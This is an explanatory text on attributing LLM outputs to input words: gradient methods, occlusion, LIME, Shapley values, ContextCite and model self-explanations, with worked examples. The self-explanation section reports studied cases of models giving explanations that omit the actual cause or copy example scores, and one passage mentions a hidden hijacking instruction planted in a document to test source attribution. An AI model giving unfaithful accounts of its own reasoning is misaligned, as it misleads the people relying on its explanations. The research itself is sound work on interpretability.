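An answer may have a hundred tokens, each with its own set of scores. Averaging these sets gives misleading results because scores for different output words aren't on the same scale. Wu and colleagues report that function words such as "the" and "is" often get much larger scores than nouns and verbs. They recommend normalising the scores for each output word before combining them, for example by dividing each score by the largest.

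It may be better not to explain every word. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed MIRAGE for systems that retrieve documents and put them in the prompt before a question. It begins by finding the output tokens that depend on the documents. For each token, it compares the model's probabilities with and without them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

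*m*ᵢ = Σ_w P_with(*w*) · log(P_with(*w*)/P_without(*w*)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the documents change nothing, *m*ᵢ is zero. If they raise one token from 0.2 to 0.9 and lower the only other candidate from 0.8 to 0.1, it is about 1.15. By default, MIRAGE keeps tokens whose *m*ᵢ is more than one standard deviation above the answer's average.

For each of these tokens, MIRAGE finds the token the model would have produced without the documents, and takes the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, the model wrote "smaller" where it would otherwise have written "PC", and the word "few" in the first document favoured "smaller". The software keeps the highest-scoring document tokens, such as the top 5%, and turns them into citations.

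On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human annotators' 83.4% of the time. The rate was 84.2% for a separate 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether a document supports a sentence, using machine translation. On longer answers, Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with citations the models wrote themselves. MIRAGE raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr 7B but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for LLaMA 2 7B, where precision fell.

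The longer answers had no human labels, so another model judged whether the cited documents supported each sentence. But a document can support a sentence without having influenced it, and can influence a sentence it doesn't support. In one case, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, and cited a document that said the code stops the siren. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. However, Zephyr could have drawn on the document and garbled it.

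Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduced Grad-ELLM, which repairs the main fault of attention weights by adding a gradient. For each number *c* in the attention output *o*, a weight *w*_c = ∂*s*/∂*o*_c measures how strongly that number pushes the logit. Token *i* then scores

*H*ᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c *w*_c · λᵢ · *v*ᵢ_c).

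Suppose the value vectors have two numbers and the gradient weights are 2 and −1. If "rare" has an attention weight of 0.5 and a value vector of (1, 0.5), it scores 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.75. If "of" has an attention weight of 0.9 but a value vector of (0.1, 0.3), its sum is negative, so ReLU sets its score to zero. The word with more attention scores zero because its content doesn't raise the label's score. Huang and Chan replace the softmax weights with a gentler scaling, so that a few tokens don't get almost all the weight, and add up the scores from several layers.

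In one example, a negative film review contains the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM highlighted the whole phrase, while other methods tended to pick out isolated words such as "positive". However, Grad-ELLM uses a ReLU that discards evidence against the chosen answer, so it can't show which words nearly changed the label.

### What the 2026 comparison found

Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with random scores and seven existing methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The seven were attention, saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a baseline) and two slower methods that alter the input or its internal representation. The comparison used two sets of film reviews, yes/no questions and two kinds of open-ended writing.

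Huang and Chan tested whether keeping the high-scoring words preserved the model's output and whether removing them changed it. Earlier versions of these tests favoured methods with high average scores, because those methods kept more words. On one set of film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words.

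No method was best overall. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the removal test for both models, but not on the keeping test, where the leading methods scored nearly the same. Some well-known methods did worse than random scores on the removal test, including attention for one model and saliency and input times gradient for the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half the words, so these results give little assurance that the methods can identify the three words that decided a label.

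On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, raw attention had the best average on the keeping test and was a close second to Grad-ELLM on the removal test. Integrated gradients, input times gradient and DeepLIFT fell slightly below random on removal. The theoretical case against attention weights is sound, but a more principled method won't necessarily do better on a given model.

The comparison favours Grad-ELLM in some ways. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines by checking which number scored best on the same tests they used to compare the methods. They ran integrated gradients with only 16 steps, below the recommended range. They also left out AttnLRP, which has strong results on LLaMa 2, so the comparison doesn't show whether Grad-ELLM outperforms it.

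### Tools and settings

Captum, a PyTorch library, includes saliency, integrated gradients and many other methods. Inseq, which Huang and Chan used for their baselines, builds on Captum and produces scores for each pair of input and output tokens. Achtibat and colleagues maintain LXT, a library for AttnLRP. All three return a neat coloured chart whatever the settings, so the user has to know what the settings mean.

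The first step is to choose the target, which is the output text to be explained. If the user doesn't specify one, Captum computes attributions for the sequence the model is most likely to generate. If the user supplies a text, Captum computes them for the log probability of that text, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Capitalization matters because "Positive" and "positive" are different tokens, and choosing the wrong one explains an answer the model didn't give. If the model wrote reasoning before the label, that reasoning is also part of the input to the final token and may receive much of the attribution score.

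The user can also explain a contrast, the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". Suppose a word in the instruction adds 1.8 to the "positive" logit and 1.7 to the "negative" logit. Its score is 1.8 for "positive" alone but only 0.1 for the contrast, because it mostly makes the model give one of the two answers, whichever it is. "Rare" might add 0.5 to "positive" and subtract 0.3 from "negative", for a contrast score of 0.8.

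When a tokenizer splits a word, as in Miglani and colleagues' example of "spending" becoming "sp" and "ending", the user has to merge the pieces' scores into one score for the word. Suppose "education" scores 0.203 and the tokenizer splits "entertainment" into pieces that score 0.300 and 0.091. Summing the pieces gives "entertainment" 0.391, which ranks it above "education", but averaging them gives 0.196, which ranks it below. Summing makes sense for integrated gradients because it preserves the total. With saliency, where every piece has a positive score, summing favours words with many pieces.

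### When the instruction takes the score

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, ran layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and checked news articles for signs of forced labour. The tokens with the highest relevance scores were typically in the task instruction, such as the question or the definition of the category, rather than in the review or article.

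The scores may still be accurate, because without the instruction the model would probably have continued the review instead of labelling it. But a high score for "classify" doesn't help a company learn why two reviews got different labels, because both prompts contain that word.

Brandl and Eberle found that contrastive LRP was not consistently more faithful, nor closer to the words that people marked, even though the figures for "positive" and "negative" suggest that explaining a contrast should help. A user can easily drop the instruction's scores and rank only the review words, which is reasonable as long as they remember that the remaining scores account for only part of the logit.

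Integrated gradients offers a cleaner solution. If the baseline keeps the instruction and blanks out only the review, then *e*ᵢ − *e*′ᵢ is zero for every instruction token, so its score is zero too. The scores of the review words add up to the difference between the logit with the review and the logit without it. This answers the narrower question of which words mattered given the instruction, which is usually what the user wants to know.

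### Why internals don't guarantee faithfulness

Qi and colleagues argue that methods based on internals are intrinsically more faithful than an outside model that checks for support, because they use information from the prediction itself. That claim is fair as a comparison with an outside model. But they also say that the choice of attribution method can significantly affect how faithful MIRAGE's citations are, so anyone with access to the internals still has to decide how to combine them.

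Part of the difficulty is that words act together, but an attribution gives each word only one number. In the toy model, the term *ab* contributes 2 to the logit and depends on both words. Sundararajan and colleagues give an even simpler case, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley method, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, gives each of them half. Knowing the function completely doesn't determine which method is better, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

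"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposes formal requirements such as completeness because experiments may not be able to distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. Meeting these requirements rules out certain errors, but the toy model's two integrated-gradients rankings both satisfy completeness and still differ on which word matters more.

A user can check how much a result depends on the settings by repeating the calculation with a second baseline and a second method. If "rare" still ranks highest, the next step is to delete it and run the model again. If it doesn't, the ranking reflects the method at least as much as the model, and nobody should present it to a customer as the reason for the label.

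## Estimating attributions from repeated queries

Deleting a word and running the model again is a good check on a gradient score, but it is also an attribution method. The user only needs to be able to send altered copies of the input and get back a number that can be compared across copies.

### Deleting one word at a time

Occlusion scores a word by how much that number falls when the word goes:

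*a*(*w*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*),

where *x* is the review and *f* is whatever the user has chosen to measure. The user never deletes the instruction, so it can't absorb the score as it often does with gradients.

In the running example, "rare" scores 0.031 when measured in probability, but probability is an awkward unit because the same change in the logits has less effect on it near 1. With two labels, the gap between the logits is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of "positive". A word that lowers the gap by 1 reduces the probability from 0.917 to 0.802 in this review, but only from 0.999 to 0.998 in a review that starts with a gap of 7. The worked examples below therefore use the gap, and all their figures are illustrative.

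The full review has a gap of 2.4. Rounded to the nearest 0.05, the gap falls to 2.05 without "rare", 1.8 without "entertainment" and 1.95 without "education", so occlusion gives the three words scores of 0.35, 0.6 and 0.45. If deleting all three, which leaves "Offers that combination of and", brought the gap to zero, the words would together account for 2.4, but their occlusion scores add up to only 1.4. The scores miss the other 1.0 because, when only one word is deleted, the other two still make the review sound favourable.

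### Random deletions and a linear fit

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deals with overlap by deleting several words at once. The software makes many copies of the review with random sets of words deleted, and records each copy as a list *z* of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted). It queries the model on every copy and then fits a linear formula to the results, choosing the constant *b* and the weights *w* that minimise

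Σᵢ π(*z*ᵢ) · (*b* + *w* · *z*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))² + λ*R*(*w*).

The function π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the optional penalty *R* favours formulas that use few words. The weights *w* are the attributions.

Three words make eight possible copies:

| Words kept, of the three | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| rare | 0.70 |
| education | 1.20 |
| entertainment | 1.50 |
| rare, education | 1.80 |
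| rare, entertainment | 1.95 |
| entertainment, education | 2.05 |
| All three | 2.40 |

If every copy counts equally and there is no penalty, the best fit has a constant of 0.25 and weights of 0.525 for "rare", 1.05 for "entertainment" and 0.825 for "education". It predicts a gap of 2.65 for the full review, which is too high because a linear formula can't represent the overlap.

LIME's weighting, π, determines whether the scores describe the effects of small edits to the review or large ones. If π gave weight only to the full review and the three single deletions, the fit would return the occlusion scores of 0.35, 0.6 and 0.45.

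### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a review, a word's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the gap when the words are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of adding | rare | entertainment | education |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare, entertainment, education | 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
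| rare, education, entertainment | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| entertainment, rare, education | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| entertainment, education, rare | 0.35 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| education, rare, entertainment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| education, entertainment, rare | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| **Average** | **0.525** | **1.050** | **0.825** |

In the first row, "rare" raises the gap from 0 to 0.7, "entertainment" raises it to 1.95, and "education" adds the last 0.45. The averages sum to the whole difference, 2.4, as Shapley values always do. They match the equally weighted fit only because these made-up numbers contain no effect that depends on all three words at once.

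The general formula groups together the orders that give the same result. For word *i* out of *d* words,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over every set of the other words and *v*(*S*) is the gap when only the words in *S* remain. An exact calculation needs 2^*d* copies, which is 256 for eight words and more than a million for twenty.

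KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of those copies. It is LIME with a particular choice of π. In an appendix, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give the weight of a copy that keeps *k* of the *d* words as

π = (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) · *k* · (*d* − *k*)],

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *d*. With eight words, a copy that keeps one or seven of them has a weight of 0.125, and a copy that keeps four has a weight of 0.00625. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *d*, so the fit has to match the empty and the full review exactly. In the three-word example all the other copies have the same weight, ⅓, and the fit returns 0.525, 1.05 and 0.825 again. For longer inputs the result depends on which copies the software happened to draw.

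### Getting a number from an API that returns words

All three methods assume that *f* is a number. An API that returns logprobs provides one, but many of the newest closed models return only text, so the user has to derive a number from that text.

One way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write a confidence between 0 and 1 beside each label, then used that number for both occlusion and LIME. For the running example, ChatGPT wrote 1.000. If it writes 1.000 again when "rare" is missing, "rare" scores zero, even if the underlying probability changed a lot. Across 100 reviews, deleting the word that occlusion ranked highest changed the label only 18% of the time with one prompt and 14% with another. Huang and colleagues concluded that the answers were too coarse for explanations of this kind. They blamed the method more than the model, since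 a person couldn't quantify the effect of one missing word in a long sentence either.

Longer answers give more to measure because their wording can change a little or a lot. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, a framework that uses a "scalarizer" to turn each answer into a number. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about Beyoncé's birthplace with "She was born and raised in Houston". If an altered passage produces the same answer, the score is 1.0. "She was born in Houston" scores 0.4, and "Not in the context" scores 0.01.

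They compared six scalarizers. Five of them need only the text of the two answers:

- Sim converts each answer into an embedding and measures the angle between the two.
- BERT matches the answers token by token, using embeddings that take the surrounding words into account.
- BART gives the new answer to a small open model and measures how likely that model would be to write the original answer.
- SUMM does almost the same thing with a summarisation model.
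- Log NLI uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The sixth, Log Prob, uses the model that is being explained. It measures how likely that model would be to write the original answer *y*, of ℓ tokens, after reading the altered input *x*:

*S*(*x*) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

This requires more than an ordinary logprob setting. The user needs the probability of the original words, but the model may write something else when the input is altered. After a drastic deletion, the original words may not appear in a short list of alternatives, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to full logits. For one open-weight model, Granite 3.3, they instead used an API that could return logprobs for text in the prompt.

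To see how much the choice matters, they used each scalarizer to explain summaries by a small model, DistilBART, and compared the resulting rankings of the input. BART and SUMM gave nearly identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.95, and BERT and Sim had a correlation of 0.91. Log Prob's rankings differed more from the others, with a correlation of 0.58 with BERT and Sim and only 0.43 with BART. Its explanations also scored best when they were judged by a different scalarizer from the one that had produced them. They recommend Log Prob where it is available and find BERT the closest substitute.

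In their user study, however, 57% of 88 machine-learning practitioners thought BERT's explanations captured the model's behaviour better, against 35% for Log Prob. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that in some cases a user may lose nothing by having only text. The study doesn't support that very well, because it measured which explanation looked right to people. The correlation of 0.58 also means that the two scalarizers often rank different parts of the input first.

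The five text-only scalarizers are of little use for a one-word label, because each gives a perfect score if the answer is "positive" again and one fixed lower score if it is "negative". The user can repeat each query many times and measure the share of "positive" answers. The user can also ask for a one-sentence assessment instead of a label, but the attributions then explain that sentence rather than the label.

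Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, make repeated queries part of their method. They replace a word with one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space, perhaps "rare" with "scarce", and collect several answers to each version of the prompt. They then use an embedding model to measure the similarities among the original answers and the similarities between the original and altered answers. If the replacement made no difference, the two sets of similarities should look alike. The more the sets differ, the higher the word's score.

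### Long inputs

A news article may have 600 words, and scoring each one separately takes hundreds of queries. MExGen begins with larger pieces and breaks up only those that matter. It scores whole sentences first and rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

ψ = 2(ξ − ξ_min)/(ξ_max − ξ_min) − 1,

where ξ is a sentence's original score. A sentence goes on to the next round if ψ reaches a threshold and the sentence is also among the top few.

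Suppose five sentences score 0.05, 0.90, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70. After rescaling, the scores become −1, 1, −0.88, −0.18 and 0.53. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a threshold of ⅓ and a limit of three sentences for DistilBART. With those settings, the software splits only the second and fifth sentences into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores everything again.

This can miss influential text. A sentence with a strongly favourable phrase and a strongly unfavourable one may score near zero as a whole, so its phrases are never tested separately. Two sentences that make the same point may also both score near zero, because each still makes the point when the other is removed.

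MExGen also limits how many pieces it deletes at once. Its version of LIME, C-LIME, removes at most two or three pieces at a time, and its version of Shapley values considers only a piece's immediate neighbours. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring pieces, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how much the output changed. On DistilBART's summaries, C-LIME did clearly better than Captum's standard LIME with the same number of queries. Plain occlusion, which deletes one piece at a time, never scored much lower than MExGen's methods. On questions about Wikipedia passages with Llama 3 8B, for example, occlusion scored 54.9, compared with 56.4 for C-LIME, 57.0 for the Shapley version and 38.5 for an established method from the SHAP software library. Occlusion is therefore a sensible default for a first look at a long document.

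### Which source led to the answer

When a model answers from documents in its prompt, the user usually wants to know which sentence the answer came from. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, repeatedly deletes a random set of sentences, each with probability one half, and records the probability *p* of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear formula for log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with one weight *w*ⱼ for each sentence. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression whose penalty, λΣ|*w*ⱼ|, sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

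The penalty suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 altered copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The number of copies needed grows roughly with *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of sentences and *k* is the number that affect the answer, so going from 100 sentences to 10,000 roughly doubles it for the same *k*. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to single tokens.

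ContextCite can find influential sentences that nobody would cite as support. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid an instruction in a document to hijack the model's answer, the method ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. ContextCite predicts less well when the pieces are single words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do, which is a reason for caution when applying it to the individual words of a film review.

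ContextCite also misses indirect influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the model's previous sentence. ContextCite may then find no source for the age, even though the document gave the birth year.

ContextCite chooses its deletions without using earlier results. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results so far to choose each deletion, treating the choice as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a gambler with a limited number of coins must decide whether to keep playing the machine that has paid best or try one that is still uncertain. Here the machines are sentences, a coin is a query, and the payout is the average logprob of the original answer.

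The software estimates each sentence's weight and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In each round it draws one plausible set of weights at random, queries the model with only the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, and updates its estimates. If the drawn weights for five sentences are 0.8, −0.2, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.3, the next query contains the first, third and fifth. A sentence with an uncertain weight will sometimes get a positive draw and be tested again, while one that has repeatedly proved useless is left out. As a result, the software gathers little evidence on sentences that count against the answer.

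The advantage is greatest when few queries are available. The table shows how far the logprob of Llama 3.1 8B's answer fell (more is better) when Pan and colleagues removed the top-ranked sentence, on questions that require combining several documents.

| Queries | Bandit method | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 |
| 40 | 0.521 | 0.475 |
| 60 | 0.526 | 0.509 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.520 |

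At 100 queries, KernelSHAP was slightly ahead when they removed the top five sentences instead of one.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite identified more influential sources than KernelSHAP, especially with few queries, but it did worse in Pan and colleagues' tests with 40 queries. The set-ups differed, and Pan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their own hardware with its own measure of the answer's probability, but ran the other methods through commercial APIs with average logprobs. Neither result shows which method is better for a new task.

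### Which methods need logprobs

| Method | What the API has to return |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | Anything that yields a number: logprobs, or text plus a scalarizer |
| MExGen with Log Prob | Full logits, or logprobs for text the user supplies |
| MExGen with the other scalarizers | Text only |
| ContextCite | Logprobs for every token of the original answer |
| Bandit method | Logprobs for every token of the original answer |
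| Rauba and colleagues' method | Text only |

ContextCite's own software uses full logits, according to Pan and colleagues, but its formula needs only the probabilities of the original tokens. For a one-word label, a list of top logprobs is enough for every method in the table if it includes the label. Pan and colleagues leave a text-only version of the bandit method as an open problem. The text-only methods also need a small model to compare the answers, but the user can run that model separately.

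### Deletions that mislead

Deleting a word often leaves text that nobody would write. "Offers that rare combination of and education" may get a different label because it lacks "entertainment", or because it is garbled. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes refused to judge such fragments, so they had to tell ChatGPT to do its best even if the sentence made no sense.

A deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John, so that sentence's score reflects both the loss of the fact about where Charlie lives and the new claim that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

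Replacing a word instead of deleting it avoids leaving a gap in the sentence, but the score then depends on the replacement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried having a language model fill the gaps and found no measurable benefit over deletion. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that reliable nearest neighbours can be hard to find. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings, so a change meant to be small might turn "good" into "bad".

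Sometimes no single deletion changes the output. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for a confident "positive". Occlusion gives both words zero, while Shapley values give each half the credit, because each word is added before the other in half of all orders.

Random deletions can miss the importance of a fact that the document repeats. If ten sentences state the same fact and each is deleted with a probability of one half, a copy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten. With 32 copies, there is about a 3% chance of seeing the answer change, and ContextCite would probably score all ten sentences as unimportant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise setting aside a few altered copies, predicting their results from the scores, and comparing the predictions with the model's behavior. That catches many bad fits, but not this one, because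 the copies set aside would almost never lose all ten sentences either. The direct test is to delete every sentence that states the fact at once.

### Telling an effect from noise

When the model samples its answers, a difference between two runs may be due to chance and not to the missing word. A user can check for this by repeating the queries and comparing the result with what chance alone would produce:

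1. Send the original and the altered review alternately, say 40 times each. Alternating them means that a change of model partway through affects both.
2. Work out the difference in the share of "positive" answers, or in the average scalarizer score.
3. Mix all 80 answers, deal them at random into two groups of 40, and work out the difference again. Repeat this several thousand times, which needs no further queries.
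4. Accept the deletion as an effect only if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Suppose the model answers "positive" in 37 of 40 runs on the original and 33 of 40 runs on the version without "rare". The rate falls by ten percentage points, but randomly shuffling the answers between the two versions produces a difference at least that large about 31% of the time, so the result is little evidence that "rare" matters. With 400 runs of each version and the same percentages, shuffling would almost never produce such a difference.

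Testing all eight words makes false alarms more likely. If none of the words had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the 95% test about one time in three. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed 5% error rate by the number of words and accept only differences larger than about 99.4% of the shuffled ones.

A non-significant result doesn't show that a word has no effect. In a clinical example, Rauba and colleagues list the five words with the largest effects on a model's treatment advice, none of them statistically significant. They take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but it could equally mean that they collected too few answers to detect a real effect, just as 40 runs would miss an effect of "rare" that 400 would detect.

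## Asking the model to explain itself

When an API returns only text, a user may need hundreds of runs of each version of the review to detect a small effect of the word "rare". A self-explanation takes one request, and the user can choose its form. The user can learn different things from it depending on that form and on whether the model writes the explanation before or after the label.

### Five forms of explanation

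The table gives a prompt for each form. The review would follow each prompt, and the replies are made up.

| Form | Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every word | Label this review positive or negative. Then score every word from −1 (pushed hardest against your label) to 1 (pushed hardest towards it). | Positive. Offers 0.2, that 0, rare 0.5, combination 0.1, of 0, entertainment 0.8, and 0, education 0.7 |
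| The top few words | Label this review positive or negative. Then list the two words that did most to decide your label, most influential first. | Positive. entertainment, education |
| A redacted input | Copy this review, but write REDACTED in place of every word you need in order to label it positive or negative. | Offers that REDACTED combination of REDACTED and REDACTED |
| A counterfactual edit | You labelled this review positive. Change as few words as possible so that you would label it negative. | Lacks that rare combination of entertainment and education |
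| Free prose | Label this review positive or negative. Then explain in one or two sentences what led you to that label. | Positive. The reviewer praises the film for both entertaining and teaching its audience. |

Word scores need a clearly defined scale. Huang and colleagues defined the ends of their scale by sentiment, whether ChatGPT scored the words before or after labelling the review. For a favourable review that mentions a "conflicted soldier", ChatGPT gave "conflicted" −0.5 when it scored first and 0.8 when it labelled first. The −0.5 seems to reflect how negative the word sounds, and the 0.8 how much it mattered to the label. The prompt in the table avoids this ambiguity by defining both ends of the scale in terms of the label.

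A model can also be asked to list the important words instead of giving numbers. Huang and colleagues thought this was a more natural request because ChatGPT, when judging a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film, had picked out a few phrases without being asked. They asked for about a fifth of the words in each review. Madsen and colleagues set no limit and asked for the words without which the sentiment could not be determined. These requests can produce different lists. If either "entertainment" or "education" would be enough on its own for "positive", a one-word list needs only one of them, but Madsen and colleagues' list needs both, because the sentiment could still be determined if only one were removed.

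Unlike a list of words, a redacted copy of a review shows which occurrence the model picked when a word appears twice. Madsen and colleagues suggest that redacting may also be easier for language models, since they are good at copying text. A model could follow the instruction by redacting the whole review, which would explain nothing, but the researchers did not see this happen.

A counterfactual edit shows a change that would reverse the answer. In one of Madsen and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant and then edited the CV to get a "yes", replacing a biology degree with one in computer science. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define the ideal counterfactual for an input *x* as

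*x*′ = the text with the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*),

where *f* is the model's label. One of their measures of closeness is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text. Counted in words, replacing "Offers" with "Lacks" is one edit in eight, for a closeness of 0.875. Replacing the whole review with "A dull film" has a closeness of zero. It would certainly get a negative label, but it says nothing about which words made the original positive. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend towards such trivial answers, and that there is a trade-off between making an edit small and making it work.

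The prompt should name the label the model gave. If the model had mistakenly called a positive review negative, a request to make the review negative would succeed without any edit.

Free prose can express things that word scores can't, such as that the review praises a combination of two qualities. It can also leave out the cause of the output entirely. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-72B whether a text about an older man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. The model gave 99.8% to "neutral", explaining that he could be sweeping inside a building. When they added the word "greyish" to describe a building in the text, the model gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the text implied he was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors, and didn't mention the added word.

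### Before or after the label

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the two possible orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. For a review *x*, a label *y* and an explanation *z*, the probabilities of the whole reply are

predict-then-explain: p(*y* | *x*) · p(*z* | *x*, *y*)

explain-then-predict: p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

In explain-then-predict, the explanation is part of the input that produces the label. If the model gives "rare" a score of −0.5, for example, that score may make it less likely to generate the label "positive". Siegel and colleagues found that models tend to be more confident in labels they give after an explanation, so inserting a word into the input was less likely to shift the label probabilities by a moderate amount.

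An explanation can influence the model's label only if the model writes the explanation first, but it can accurately describe how the model reaches the label whether it comes before or after. Siegel and colleagues treat influence and accuracy as separate questions.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues measured how the order affected ChatGPT's accuracy on 100 film reviews.

| What ChatGPT wrote | Accuracy |
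|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then label | 85% |
| Label, then the top few words | 83% |
| The top few words, then label | 80% |

Accuracy fell even when the explanation came second, because the request for it was already in the prompt when ChatGPT generated the label. Huang and colleagues think putting the scores first lowered accuracy more because word scores can't capture the reasoning behind a judgement of sentiment. By contrast, writing out the steps often helps with maths problems.

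The drop from 92% to 88% is weak evidence because it amounts to only four reviews. Even if only those four changed, all for the worse, the chance of them all changing in the same direction would be one in eight, the same as four coin tosses all landing the same way. The seven-review gap between "label only" and "scores first" is harder to attribute to chance. The prompts also had differences besides the explanation. For example, only the longer ones included an instruction for ChatGPT to do its best even if the sentence made no sense. These percentages describe a 2023 model and are now mainly of historical interest, but any text before the label can also affect it in current models.

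### A new prompt makes a new model

A model's output depends on its parameters and on everything in the prompt, so Huang and colleagues warn that changing the prompt in effect produces a different model. Suppose a company labels its reviews with a prompt that asks only for the label, but uses a longer prompt when a customer wants an explanation. The explanation then describes what the model does with the longer prompt, which may differ from what it does with the usual one.

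This is a practical problem. Accuracy fell from 92% to 85%, so at least seven of the 100 reviews must have received different labels under the two prompts. For those reviews, the explanation would justify a label the company never used. Even where the labels agree, the model may have relied on different words under each prompt.

When Huang and colleagues compared self-explanations with occlusion and LIME, they used the same long prompt for every altered copy of a review and discarded the explanations the model returned with the labels. They couldn't do this for the lists of top words, which need their own prompt, so they treated those lists as if an outside explainer had written them.

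A user can avoid most of the problem by keeping the usual prompt unchanged and asking for the explanation in a follow-up message, because the request can't change a label that the model has already produced. Kalyvas and colleagues tried this with counterfactuals and got the most faithful edits in 12 of 20 settings when they kept the label and the request in one conversation.

The follow-up can come later. If the model wrote no reasoning, sending back an exact copy of the conversation reproduces the activations behind the label, apart from small rounding differences. But if the model wrote reasoning and the provider removes it before the follow-up, the model has to explain the label without the text that led to it.

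If an application needs the label and the explanation in a single reply, the company should use the longer prompt for every review, including those nobody will ask about. If it wants to keep both prompts, it can run them on a few hundred reviews and count how often the labels differ.

### What the round scores suggest

The reviews in Huang and colleagues' experiment averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT gave those words few distinct scores. It used an average of 2.72 distinct scores per review when it scored the words before labelling the review, and 5.69 when it labelled the review first. In the running example, "entertainment" and "education" tied for first place. Huang and colleagues broke such ties at random when a test needed a full ranking.

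They attribute the round numbers to training that rewards human-like answers, since a person is unlikely to give a word a score of 0.6423. The rounding alone doesn't show that the scores are invented, because someone who had measured the effects might also round them. However, a further experiment makes it doubtful that ChatGPT measured anything.

Huang and colleagues put a few scored reviews in the prompt, with word scores such as 0.825 for "great". ChatGPT's scores for a new review were no longer round, but it gave "great" exactly 0.825, as in the prompt, and scored fifteen words at 0.033 each. A word's effect on a label depends on the rest of the sentence, so it would rarely be identical to three decimal places in two different reviews. ChatGPT seems to have copied the score from the example. Huang and colleagues call this "fundamentally flawed" because the explanation should reflect the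 model's own reasoning.

### Whether a model has access to its own workings

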